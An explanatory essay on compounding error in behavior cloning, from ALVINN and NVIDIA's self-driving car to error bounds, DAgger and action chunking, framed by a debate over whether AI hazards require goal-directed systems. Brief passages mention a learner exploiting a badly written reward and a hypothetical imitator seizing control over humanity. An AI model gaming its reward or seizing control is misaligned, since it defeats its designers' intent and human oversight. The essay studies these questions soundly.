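# Compounding errors in imitation learning as evidence about AI systems without goals

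## What is behavior cloning, and why does it matter to a dispute about goals?

Behavior cloning trains a machine to act by having it copy recorded actions. An engineer collects examples of what a competent person or program did in many situations, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that reproduces those choices as closely as it can. Behavior cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning, which is machine learning from demonstrations, and it is common in robotics and self-driving research.

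Behavior cloning has a well-known weakness called compounding error. Once the trained system acts on its own, a small mistake can lead it into a situation that its training recordings never covered. It is more likely to make mistakes there, and these take it even further from what it was trained on. For roboticists this is an engineering problem, but it also bears on a dispute in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people in that field think the gravest dangers come from systems that pursue their own goals. Some take compounding error as evidence that goals are not the root cause of the danger, because a system that copies behavior was given no goal and can still go badly wrong.

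### A car that copies a driver

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how the chip company NVIDIA used behavior cloning to steer a car. The team mounted three cameras behind the windshield and recorded video along with the human driver's steering angle. They gathered about 72 hours of driving, most of it in central New Jersey. Each training example paired one image with one steering command. A neural network with about 250,000 adjustable numbers took in the image and produced its own command, and training changed those numbers to reduce the squared difference between the network's command and the human's. After training, the network steered from the center camera alone, at 30 frames per second.

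In the standard vocabulary, a state is the situation the system faces at one moment, which for this car is roughly what the camera shows. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, written π(s) = a, where s is the image and a is the steering command. The expert is the person or program whose actions the policy copies, in this case the driver. The horizon, written T, is the number of steps in one run of the task. Ten minutes of driving at 30 commands per second gives T = 18,000.

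Some writers include goals in the definition of "policy". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the strategy an agent uses to achieve its goals or maximize its rewards. The neutral meaning is safer here because people disagree about whether a copied rule serves any goal of its own.

Bojarski and colleagues wrote that with data from only the human driver, "the car will slowly drift off the road". This happens because they had selected stretches where the driver was keeping to a lane, which supplied few pictures of a car halfway out of it. So they added images from the two side cameras, along with images shifted and rotated by computer, and gave each one a steering command that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. On a typical drive from their office, the car then steered itself about 98% of the time,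 excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

The drift is a covariate shift, meaning that the situations the policy meets in use differ from those in training, while the right response to each situation stays the same. Snow would also cause a covariate shift for a car trained in summer, but a cloned policy causes the shift through its own actions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that the policy may first deviate because its network lacks the capacity to reproduce everything the expert does. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook based on a Stanford course, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues describe how small prediction errors then accumulate until the robot has to act in situations that the demonstrations barely cover.

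Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put the mismatch into mathematics. Write ℓ(s, π) for the loss, a measure of how far the policy's action in state s departs from the expert's. Write d_expert for the distribution of states that the expert visits and d_π for the distribution that the policy π visits when it is in control. Then:

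- behavior cloning minimizes the average of ℓ(s, π) over states drawn from d_expert;
- performance in use depends on the average of ℓ(s, π) over states drawn from d_π.

The policy appears twice in the second quantity, so changing it changes both the responses and the states that call for a response. Ordinary supervised learning, which fits a rule to labeled examples, assumes that examples arrive independently from one fixed distribution. That assumption fails here. Engineers usually can't calculate d_π in advance and can only learn about it by running the policy. Ross and colleagues report that in the worst case the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of T. Their remedy, DAgger, collects the expert's answers in states that the learner itself has reached.

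A low error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a policy can drive. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a driving simulator, treats a low error on held-back recordings as necessary but not sufficient. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, makes the same point about a robot hand, where a slightly misaligned grasp can produce a view that no demonstration contained. According to *TerraTransfer* (2026), developers of driving systems that go straight from camera image to control command still usually train them first to imitate logged human driving, then fine-tune them. Some developers use reinforcement learning in a simulator for the fine-tuning, specifically to counter covariate shift.

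### Copying compared with learning from reward

Reinforcement learning, the main alternative to copying, selects behavior by its outcomes. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and the learner tries actions and comes to favor those that lead to more reward. A car trained this way might get a point for each second in its lane and lose a thousand for a crash. Formally, training searches for the policy that maximizes the expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) over the steps of a run, where R is the reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

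Behavior cloning doesn't require the car to move during training. The squared error compares the model's command with the recorded one and ignores where the car would end up. An error on a wide empty road therefore gets the same penalty as an equally large error beside a ravine.

Gammelli and colleagues give practical reasons to prefer copying. Good reward functions are hard to write, a learner may exploit a badly written one in ways nobody wanted, and trial and error with a real machine can be expensive or unsafe. Two of these reasons concern safety, which is part of why it is interesting that copying avoids the usual problems with rewards but introduces compounding error.

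Behavior cloning is one form of imitation learning, though the boundary between it and other forms is not sharp. Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from demonstrations, but it infers a reward function from them and then searches for a policy that maximizes it. Engineers can also rank demonstrations by the reward they earned and clone only the best, so that outcomes affect which data the system learns from. The argument about goals relies on plain behavior cloning, in which the system trains on fixed recordings without reward or practice.

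### Three meanings of "objective"

People use the word "objective" for different things. One is the training objective, the quantity that the training process minimizes or maximizes. For the NVIDIA car, this was the mean squared steering error. Every system trained this way has a training objective, but the finished system does not necessarily pursue it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a bottle cap, which does no searching itself but keeps water in a bottle because a human designer searched for a shape that would.

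The expert also had goals. The driver in New Jersey presumably wanted to get somewhere unhurt, and those aims shaped the recorded steering commands. A network that copies the driver well will tend to serve those aims, whether or not anything inside it represents them.

The third meaning is a goal that the trained system itself pursues. A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome, and changes them when that effect changes. Suppose a mechanic reverses the steering linkage, so that a command to go left turns the wheels right. A car that steered in order to stay in its lane would reverse its commands once it could detect the change, while a car that only mapped images to commands would keep giving the same command for each image and leave the road.

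Hubinger and colleagues use a stricter notion than this. They count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents, and they call such a learned system a mesa-optimizer. Whether a network qualifies depends on its internal workings, so observers cannot settle the matter from its behavior alone. They also point out that describing an object as optimizing for whatever it does tells us nothing, because the description fits any object, even a bottle cap. Saying that a cloned car's goal is to do whatever it does therefore doesn't show that the car has a goal.

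An expert's goal might still produce a goal in the copy. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a post on an online forum, sketches how. Human judgment involves planning, so a close copy of it may contain an approximation of that planning, possibly a faulty one. For instance, if the person plans only a limited time ahead, the copy might plan without that limit.

### The argument from compounding errors

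The argument uses "objective" in the sense of a goal that the system itself pursues. It has four steps:

1. A behavior-cloned policy has no objective of its own. Its training only fits recorded actions.
2. Such a policy still fails, sometimes dangerously, when the situations it meets differ from those in its training data.
3. So hazards of this kind do not need the pursuit of an objective.
4. So compounding errors weaken the root-cause claim, the claim that AI safety problems arise mainly because systems pursue objectives of their own.

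The expert that a cloned policy copies had a goal, so the premise that the policy has no objective is open to question. Bojarski and colleagues also used corrections to teach their car to return to a position they had chosen, and it is not obvious whether this training gives a learner a goal or only more examples to copy. The premise about dangerous failure depends on why small errors grow and whether a different design could prevent it.

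If both premises hold, a single genuine case shows that some hazards arise without a goal. The last step of the argument needs more evidence, because the root-cause claim concerns what *mainly* produces AI safety problems. The strength of that step depends on who makes the claim and which dangers it covers. For example, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, locate the root cause of worries about misaligned AI in "learned implicit agency", goal-directed behavior that the designers never specified. The strength of the step also depends on whether the failures of current systems look more like a car drifting out of its lane or like the pursuit of a goal.

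The answer affects what engineers should build. If goals are the cause, leaving them out is a remedy, and several researchers have proposed doing so. Rohin Shah, in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), argued that even a superintelligent system need not pursue a goal, and that the field should look for designs that do not. He also thought that economic efficiency would by default push developers toward goal-directed systems, so leaving goals out may mean giving up some efficiency. When a reader pressed him about which systems count as goal-directed, he called imitation learning an unclear case.

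Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, are more definite, at least about human extinction. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating humans very poorly, and they expect advanced imitators to imitate well. Covariate shift is a familiar way for imitation to become poor, but a car running off the road is very different from an AI gaining control over humanity.

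In 2026, Bengio and colleagues proposed addressing the problem by giving a predictor consequence-invariant training, in which nothing rewards or selects a model for what its outputs bring about in the world. Behavior cloning from a fixed set of recordings seems to meet that condition too. It does not meet all their requirements, however, because they think imitating people plausibly passes on human drives, and they want the predictor to treat human statements as evidence to explain rather than behavior to copy.

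If goals are not the cause, or are only one cause among several, then building a system without goals leaves hazards in place. The drifting car would need wider data or an expert's corrections even if it had no goals. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument covers harm from goals that a predictor might have acquired unnoticed, but it excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A car that leaves the road because its training data held no pictures of the shoulder has made something very like an honest mistake, so their argument would not cover it.

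## Why do a cloned policy's small errors grow?

Engineers ran into compounding error early in the history of self-driving vehicles. The mathematical account came about two decades later.

### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

*ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a 1989 paper by Pomerleau, describes a neural network that steered a van. The network used a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and readings from a laser range finder to choose among 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 artificial images showing the road from many positions and angles. It then drove the van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus.

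He hoped to train the network next on real images while a person drove, but he foresaw that examples of accurate driving would not be enough. The network would also need examples of how to return to the center of the road after a mistake.

Pomerleau carried out the plan in a later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A person drove the van, and the network learned to match the current camera image to the direction in which the person was steering. Because the driver kept to the middle of the road, the recordings didn't show how to steer back to it. Pomerleau therefore used software to make fourteen shifted copies of each image, seven to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 0.25 meters. The software moved nearby parts of the picture further than distant ones to keep the perspective right, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to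 allow for each shift. As a result, fourteen of every fifteen new examples showed the van in a simulated position, with a steering direction calculated by the software.

The network trained for about five minutes while the person drove at about 4 miles per hour. It could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had not trained on. NVIDIA's team later used the same idea.

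Pomerleau did not report a run without the shifted images, so his results don't show how badly the van would have driven. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) gives better evidence, describing a policy that learned to steer a car in a racing video game from recordings of a person playing. The car failed three or four times per lap on average, often by leaving the road.

Bagnell argues that the policy's errors were not independent, because each wrong turn changed the image it had to respond to next. He rejects two other explanations. He doesn't think the policy was too simple for the task, because he reports that a linear policy, which computes a weighted sum of image features, was adequate. He also doesn't think it had fitted quirks of a small data set, because its errors on recordings held back from training were close to its training errors, and even a very large training set did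 not fix the driving.

### Deriving the bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the proof line by line. It concerns a run of T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of a run under the policy π. Write e for the policy's error rate, meaning the average probability that its action differs from the expert's in the states that the expert visits. Then

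J(π) ≤ J(expert) + T²e.

The argument is easiest to follow if the error rate is the same at every step:

1. Until its first mistake, the policy has taken the same actions as the expert, so it is still in states that the expert would visit. The chance that its first mistake comes at any particular step is therefore at most e.
2. The chance of at least one mistake by step t is at most the sum of these chances over steps 1 to t, which is te.
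3. After a mistake, the policy may be in states that the expert never visits. The error rate e puts no limit on what it does there, so the proof assumes the worst and lets every step from the mistake onward cost 1 more than the expert would have paid.
4. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most te, which is the chance that the policy has already made a mistake multiplied by the most that the mistake can cost at that step.
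5. Adding this up over the run gives e(1 + 2 + … + T) = eT(T + 1)/2.

The total is of order T²e. Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), in their Carnegie Mellon lecture notes *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, get almost the same figure by counting the steps that follow each mistake. A mistake at step t can spoil the remaining T − t steps, and summing T − t over all T steps gives T(T − 1)/2.

The sum in the last step is about half of T²e. The theorem uses the full T²e because a policy's mistakes may be spread unevenly over the run, and mistakes near the start can ruin more steps than later ones.

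### A run of a thousand steps

Suppose that e = 0.001 and T = 1,000, so the policy's action differs from the expert's once in a thousand steps on average, and that each step carries the same independent risk of a mistake. The chance of at least one mistake by step t is then 1 − 0.999ᵗ. If the policy never recovers from a mistake, this is also the chance that it is off course at step t. Adding up these chances over all 1,000 steps gives an expected total of about 368 steps off course.

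If each mistake costs only the step on which it happens, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

The average loss of 368 steps covers very different runs. About 37% of runs contain no mistake and lose no steps. The other 63% lose an average of about 580 steps.

When the policy can't recover, the loss grows much faster than the length of the run. A run of 100 steps loses 4.9 steps on average, and a run ten times longer loses about 75 times as many. The loss can't keep growing this fast, because a run cannot lose more steps than it has. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) therefore bounds the loss by at most the smaller of T and T²e, up to a constant factor. At 10,000 steps the expected loss is about 9,000, only 24 times the loss at 1,000 steps.

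A policy that never recovers from a mistake must also be far more accurate than one that recovers at once. To keep the expected loss over 1,000 steps to one step, it can make only about two mistakes per million steps, while a policy that recovers at once can make one per thousand.

Mistakes can do even more damage when they are concentrated in one state. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, a Harvard lecture (Janson, 2024), gives an example with three states. From the starting state, the right action leads to a good state, where the expert stays and collects a reward of 1 at every step. The wrong action leads to a bad state with no reward, which the expert never enters and where the policy keeps choosing wrongly. The policy errs in the starting state with probability Te and never errs in the good state, so its average error rate over the expert's T-step run is e. Its expected loss is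 Te(T − 1). If e = 0.001 and T = 1,000, then Te = 1, so the policy always takes the wrong first step. It agrees with the expert in 99.9% of the recorded situations but loses the reward on 999 of 1,000 steps.

### What decides whether a policy recovers

Losses of 1, 368 and 999 steps are all compatible with the same score on the expert's recordings. They differ because of what happens after a mistake. To see how much recovery matters, suppose that the policy goes off course with probability 0.001 at each step, and that once off course it has some fixed chance per step of getting back. The expected losses are then:

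| Chance per step of getting back | Expected steps off course out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 284 |
| 1% | 83 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 100% | 1 |

Even a 1% chance of recovery per step removes more than three-quarters of the loss. It also makes the loss roughly proportional to the length of the run, with a run of 10,000 steps losing about 900.

The 0.1% row matches an example that Ross and colleagues credit to Kääriäinen (2006). A program labels a sequence of items with 0 or 1, using the label of the previous item to choose the next. In training, it is given the correct previous label and errs once in a thousand times, but in use it is given its own previous label. In the simplest version, where every correct label is the same, one slip makes all the following labels wrong until a second slip reverses it. The program gets about 284 labels wrong out of 1,000. Its errors grow because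 its own output is part of its next input, which can happen in tasks other than driving. Sokolov relates the effect to machine translation, where some researchers suspect that it contributes to fabricated text.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how the same loop can occur in a car when the driving policy receives its own previous action as part of its input. Human drivers who are braking are usually still braking a fraction of a second later, so in the recordings the previous action predicts the next one very well. A policy that relies on it will score well on those recordings. But when the policy brakes by mistake, its next input includes that braking, which makes it more likely to brake again, and the car may stay stopped when it should be moving.

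The chance of recovery depends partly on the environment. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a walker on a wide, flat field with one on a narrow mountain ridge. Both might take a wrong step equally often, but the walker on the field carries on, while the one on the ridge may fall. Ross and colleagues measure this difference with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. On the field u is small, and on the ridge it can be close to the number of steps left in the run. When u is small, methods that train on the situations the learner itself reaches, such as DAgger, can keep the extra cost proportional to T.

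An expert's ability to recover from errors does not help a cloned policy that has no examples of recovery. A person could easily have steered Pomerleau's van back from a meter off center, but without the images shifted to show the van off center, the network would have had no data from which to learn the maneuver. On a mountain ridge, where a fall can't be undone, recovery data would help only before the fall, for instance by showing how to step back from the edge.

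Bagnell therefore advises treating T as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can keep having effects, rather than as the number of decisions in a run. If NVIDIA's car reliably returns to its lane within two seconds, a mistake affects only about 60 of the 18,000 steering commands in a ten-minute drive.

### The place of goals in the derivation

The derivation uses an error rate, the fact that actions affect later states, and a limit on the cost of each step, but no goal of the policy. The cost is a score that an outside observer keeps. Behavior cloning never gives this score to the policy, and the bound holds for any cost between 0 and 1. Errors can grow even in a program as simple as Kääriäinen's labeler, which switches at random between two conditions, right and wrong, so it would be strange to say that it wants its labels to be wrong.

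A system's errors can grow faster than the length of its run even if the system has no objective. This supports one claim in the argument from compounding errors, that hazards of this kind do not require a system to pursue an objective.

The derivation can't show whether a particular cloned policy has a goal, because the bound would also hold for a policy that pursued one and disagreed with the expert at the same rate in the expert's states. The bound also doesn't measure how serious a failure is in human terms. Whoever applies the theorem chooses the scale, so a wrong label in one problem and a car crash in another can both be scored as 1.

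### A worst-case bound

T²e is an upper limit on the extra cost. A policy reaches it only if it makes its mistakes early, never recovers, and incurs the maximum cost at every later step. Janson's example meets all three conditions, so no lower limit holds for every problem, though a policy driving on an ordinary road may meet none of the conditions.

The bound also covers every policy with error rate e, including policies that training would be unlikely to produce. Ross and Bagnell showed that their bound was tight by giving an example in which a policy with a small error rate does extremely badly. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning matches the expert on that example after one demonstration, because a policy that copies the expert's recorded choices gets the whole run right. The example shows that a low error rate does not guarantee good performance, but it doesn't show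 that cloning would have produced the bad policy. Later work has examined whether there is a harder problem on which every possible learner does badly.

Researchers today still describe the bound as a possibility. Swamy (2026) writes in the doctoral thesis *Efficient Interactive Learning* that methods that train only on stored data "can produce policies with quadratically compounding errors". Results in practice vary, as the bound allows. Bagnell's racing car kept failing however much recorded driving it learned from, but Spencer and colleagues found that plain behavior cloning gave excellent results on the simulated tasks commonly used to compare imitation methods. They concluded that those tasks were too easy to reveal the compounding that engineers meet in real vehicles.

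## Is this growth inevitable, or does it depend on design?

Compounding error is not inevitable. How fast errors grow depends mainly on which policies the learner can represent and which situations its recordings cover. Some cloned policies work well over long runs, and researchers have proved that under certain conditions the length of the run hardly matters. Under other conditions, errors can grow even faster than the square of the run's length.

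Spencer and colleagues use these two questions to sort imitation problems into three regimes. A learner can represent the expert if some setting of its adjustable numbers would reproduce the expert's choices exactly. Otherwise, theorists call the problem misspecified.

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the states the learner reaches? | Extra cost of plain cloning |
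|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | None, given unlimited data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes | At most TCue or T²e, whichever is smaller |
| Hard | No | No | Up to T²e |

As before, e is the error rate in the expert's states, and u is the most loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over right after it. C measures coverage. No state is more than C times as common in the learner's runs as in the expert's.

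Suppose a drone learns to fly through a forest from a pilot's recordings, and its network is too simple to match the pilot exactly. If the pilot sometimes drifts toward a tree and steers away, the recordings include examples of how to recover, and the problem may be in the Goldilocks regime. If the pilot always stays well away from the trees, the problem is in the hard regime.

Spencer and colleagues suspect that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice. In this regime, an engineer with a good simulator can improve on plain cloning without going back to the expert. They run the learner in the simulator, estimate how much more often it reaches each situation than the expert did, and give the matching recordings more weight in training. If the weights are accurate, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to T.

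These regimes assume unlimited data. Later work has asked what happens when the number of demonstrations is limited, and the answers are less tidy.

### When the learner can represent the expert

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with log loss. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the expert chose. Developers train language models with the same loss. Foster and colleagues proved that if the learner can represent the expert, the loss in performance does not explicitly depend on T.

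To see why, suppose that the expert's policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state, and that the learner chooses among N deterministic policies, including the expert's.

1. Take a policy that departs from the expert at some point in a fraction p of all runs. The chance that it agrees with all n recorded runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−pn).
2. There are fewer than N such policies, so the chance that any of them agrees with every recording is at most N × exp(−pn).
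3. This chance is below a small number δ whenever p is greater than log(N/δ)/n.
4. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that fits all the recordings departs from the expert in at most a fraction log(N/δ)/n of runs.
5. A departure can cost at most R, the largest total reward that a run can offer. The expected loss is therefore at most R × log(N/δ)/n.

The bound does not depend on T, the number of steps in a run. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, the policy departs from the expert in at most 1.8% of runs, whether a run lasts ten steps or ten thousand. Foster and colleagues' theorem also covers learned policies that choose partly at random, with a bound of the same form that is eight times as large.

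Foster and colleagues' result is consistent with the quadratic bound. The bound limits how badly a flawed policy can perform, however unlikely training is to choose it, while their result takes that likelihood into account. For example, a policy with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of error at each step has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of matching ten recorded runs of 1,000 steps each, so training will almost certainly prefer a perfect policy if one is available.

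The loss bound can still depend on the horizon, T, through R and N. R is 1 if a robot earns a single point for finishing its task, but it equals T if the robot can earn a point at every step, and then the loss can grow in proportion to T. N, the number of candidate policies, need not depend on T if the learner uses one rule throughout the run, but log N grows in proportion to T if it learns a separate rule for each step. With both a reward and a separate rule at every step, the bound grows with T² again. Experts who choose at random are also harder to copy. Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general when such experts can earn a reward at every step, though a condition similar to recoverability reduces it to linear.

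They tested the main prediction with a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, Beamrider. In each case they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, cloned it, and varied the length of the run. The cloned walker's shortfall from the expert's performance, adjusted for run length, stayed about the same from 50 to 500 steps. In Beamrider, the shortfall decreased slightly between 50 and 300 steps.

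The standard tests that Spencer and colleagues examined seem easy in the same sense. With 25 demonstrations, a cloned policy for a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah scored 4,605, and its expert scored 4,487. Cloning was less reliable on a four-legged robot called Ant, where it averaged 3,353 and the expert averaged 4,186. Spencer and colleagues also repeated experiments in which others had reported poor results from cloning. They got reasonable results by using better optimization and different networks, which suggests that some apparent failures of cloning were due to poor training.

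### When no available policy matches the expert

Misspecification is common outside these tests. A human driver remembers the last few minutes and can hear a siren, while the policy may receive only the latest camera image. A small language model may lack the capacity to match the large one it copies.

In these cases every available policy disagrees with the recordings at some steps, so training has to choose among imperfect policies. A penalty that adds up the errors at each step gives no extra weight to a mistake that will cause problems later.

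In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) compared complete runs by the learner and the expert using the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They proved that if the best available policy is at a squared distance of 0.001 from the expert over a run of T steps, log-loss cloning can choose a policy whose squared distance is of the order of 0.001 × T, up to a fixed maximum. Over a long enough run, the learner may behave very differently from the expert even though a policy close to the expert's was available.

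Part of this growth comes from the choice of algorithm. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the recordings contain enough information to avoid the factor of T. A known statistical method avoids it by choosing the policy that does best in its worst comparison with any other policy, but searching for that policy is impractical for large models. Practical methods that add up a loss over steps can't avoid a factor proportional to T in the worst case. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, even for a simple class of sequence models. Extra computation can reduce it somewhat, at least when each step has only two possible actions.

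*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi et al., 2025) found signs of the same problem in simulated robots, using a running two-legged walker, a walking dog and a walking humanoid. The experts could read the simulator's exact state, while the learners saw only the last three camera images. As runs lengthened from 50 to 450 steps, cloned policies performed much worse relative to the expert, even after adjusting for the larger total reward available in longer runs. Run length had less effect on the performance of policies trained with DAgger.

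Song and colleagues contrast this with Foster and colleagues' walker experiment, in which the learner could represent the expert and the results depended little on the horizon. They suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental source of compounding errors than having too few demonstrations. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from comparing two papers whose tasks and training also differed in other ways. An experiment that changed only what the learner could see would be a cleaner test.

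In their theory, the harm from poor sensors also depends on how predictable the results of the robot's movements are. If the results are predictable, successive observations narrow down the true state, and the gap between the best imitation and the expert does not grow with the length of the run, T. If the results are highly random, old observations may be of little use for working out the current state, so even the best available policy can fall further behind the expert as the run gets longer.

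### When actions are continuous

The T²e bound treats each action as either right or wrong. That suits a choice between words or chess moves, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, and a learner almost never reproduces the expert's exact angle. So e is close to 1 and the bound is useless. For actions like these, it is more informative to measure how large the errors are and whether they shrink or grow from one step to the next.

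Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied this question under conditions that seem favorable to the learner. The machine is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially fast, whether the expert is controlling it or nobody is. The expert is deterministic and smooth, so it responds to similar states with similar actions. They proved that there are still problems of this kind where every smooth, deterministic learner that has only the expert's recordings makes a larger error in use than in the expert's states, by a factor that grows exponentially with T.

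Exponential growth is much worse than quadratic growth. If each step enlarges an error by 10%, an error of one millimeter grows to more than a meter after 73 steps. If the initial error is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, an engineer has to double the number of demonstrations for about every seven steps added to the run to keep the final error constant.

The proof uses two machines that respond differently to commands, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own machine stable but would make the other unstable. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which machine it has. Doing nothing would keep both machines stable but would imitate either expert poorly. Any smooth policy that imitates well in the recorded states will make at least one of the machines unstable, and small errors then grow at every step.

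In a simulation of one such machine, Simchowitz and colleagues compared learned policies with random commands and with no commands at all. Both alternatives had larger errors at first, but those errors did not build up, and both eventually did better than every learned policy. The machine was stable when left alone, so the growth came from how the learned policies responded to their own errors.

Like the quadratic lower bound, this is a worst-case result. It applies only when the learner doesn't know how the machine responds to commands, and it doesn't cover policies that commit to several actions at once or whose randomness depends on the state. Plain cloning works if the expert keeps the machine stable and the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Pomerleau's shifted road images gave his van's training data a similar spread.

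The machine being controlled may be unstable on its own, like a pole balanced on a hand. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in this setting, no method that learns only from ordinary recordings of the expert can avoid exponential growth in its errors in every case.

### When the expert makes mistakes

The earlier results assume that the recordings show the behavior the engineer wants. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who sometimes makes mistakes. At each step, with probability η, the recorded action comes from noise instead of the expert's true policy. The aim is to perform as well as the expert would without the mistakes.

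They proved that the number of demonstrations needed for this can grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − η)ᵀ, even if the learner knows how often the slips occur and what they look like. The quantity (1 − η)ᵀ is the chance that a demonstration contains no slips. With a slip rate of 1%, a 100-step run can require about 2.7 times as many demonstrations as it would without slips, and a 1,000-step run about 23,000 times as many. The increase becomes substantial once η exceeds about 1/T, or one slip per run.

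Sriraman and colleagues investigated why cloning can do worse than querying the expert online, even when one language model copies another with the same architecture and misspecification is not an obvious cause. In one test, models learned to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the expert's steps, methods that queried the expert about the learner's own attempts did much better than copying a fixed set of recordings. They found the same pattern on school mathematics problems.

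The exponential growth applies only to a learner that is supposed to do better than the expert in its recordings. If the engineer accepts a copy that makes mistakes as often as the expert does, Foster and colleagues' guarantee still applies, because the target is then the flawed expert in the recordings.

### Reducing the growth without adding a goal

Roboticists use several techniques that reduce compounding while training the policy only to predict recorded actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two of them.

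The first is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions from the current state and carries out several of them before observing the state again. Zhang and colleagues proved that long enough chunks prevent exponential error growth if the machine is stable on its own. While a chunk is running, the policy cannot make its latest error worse by responding to it, and the machine's stability makes the error fade. Many robot arms meet this condition because a built-in controller keeps the arm close to the position the policy commands.

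The second technique, noise injection, is for machines that are not stable on their own but that the expert can keep under control. During some demonstrations, the engineer adds small random disturbances to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out. These push the machine slightly off its usual path, so the recordings include the expert's responses. The noise that Sriraman and colleagues studied instead corrupts the actions that the learner is supposed to copy.

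Zhang and colleagues proved that noise injection can prevent exponential growth in errors without repeated expert corrections. On the simulated HalfCheetah, adding enough noise worked about as well as methods that return to the expert several times. On a simulated humanoid, noise injection was more reliable than those methods, partly because early versions of a learned policy can perform so badly that the situations they reach are not very useful for training.

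Song and colleagues report that changing the expert can also help. When their simulated robots had noisy motors, the robots performed better after copying some experts trained with even noisier motors than after copying one trained for the actual conditions. The improvement was large for the humanoid and modest for the dog. Song and colleagues suggest that extra noise produces a smoother expert, whose actions change less between states that a learner might confuse.

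### Why does action chunking work?

Almost all recent large robot policies use action chunking, but researchers disagree about why it helps. A common explanation is that it shortens the effective horizon. A robot that carries out ten actions at a time makes 100 decisions in a run of 1,000 steps, so it has fewer chances to respond badly to its own errors.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested whether chunking works by reducing the number of decisions a policy makes. They used delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on what the robot observed several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so it should not help if this explanation is right.

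They compared the methods on Libero and Robomimic, two sets of simulated manipulation tasks with human demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the tests.

| Test | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
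| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, a fixed delay roughly matched or beat chunking. Lazzati and colleagues therefore reject the shorter horizon as the main explanation, though they agree that chunking reduces compounding error. They argue that an older observation is more like the training data because the robot had strayed less from the expert's path when it was made. In one mathematical setting, the loss of an ordinary policy can grow as 2ᵀ, while k-step chunks and a k-step delay both limit the growth to (k + 1)^(T/k). For T = 100 and k = 50, these factors are about 10³⁰ and 2,601.

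Delayed policies can also copy some habits that depend on the past. In one Libero task, people opening a drawer paused after reaching the handle. A policy that receives only the current observation can't measure how long it has paused, but a delayed policy can use an image from before the pause to time the pull.

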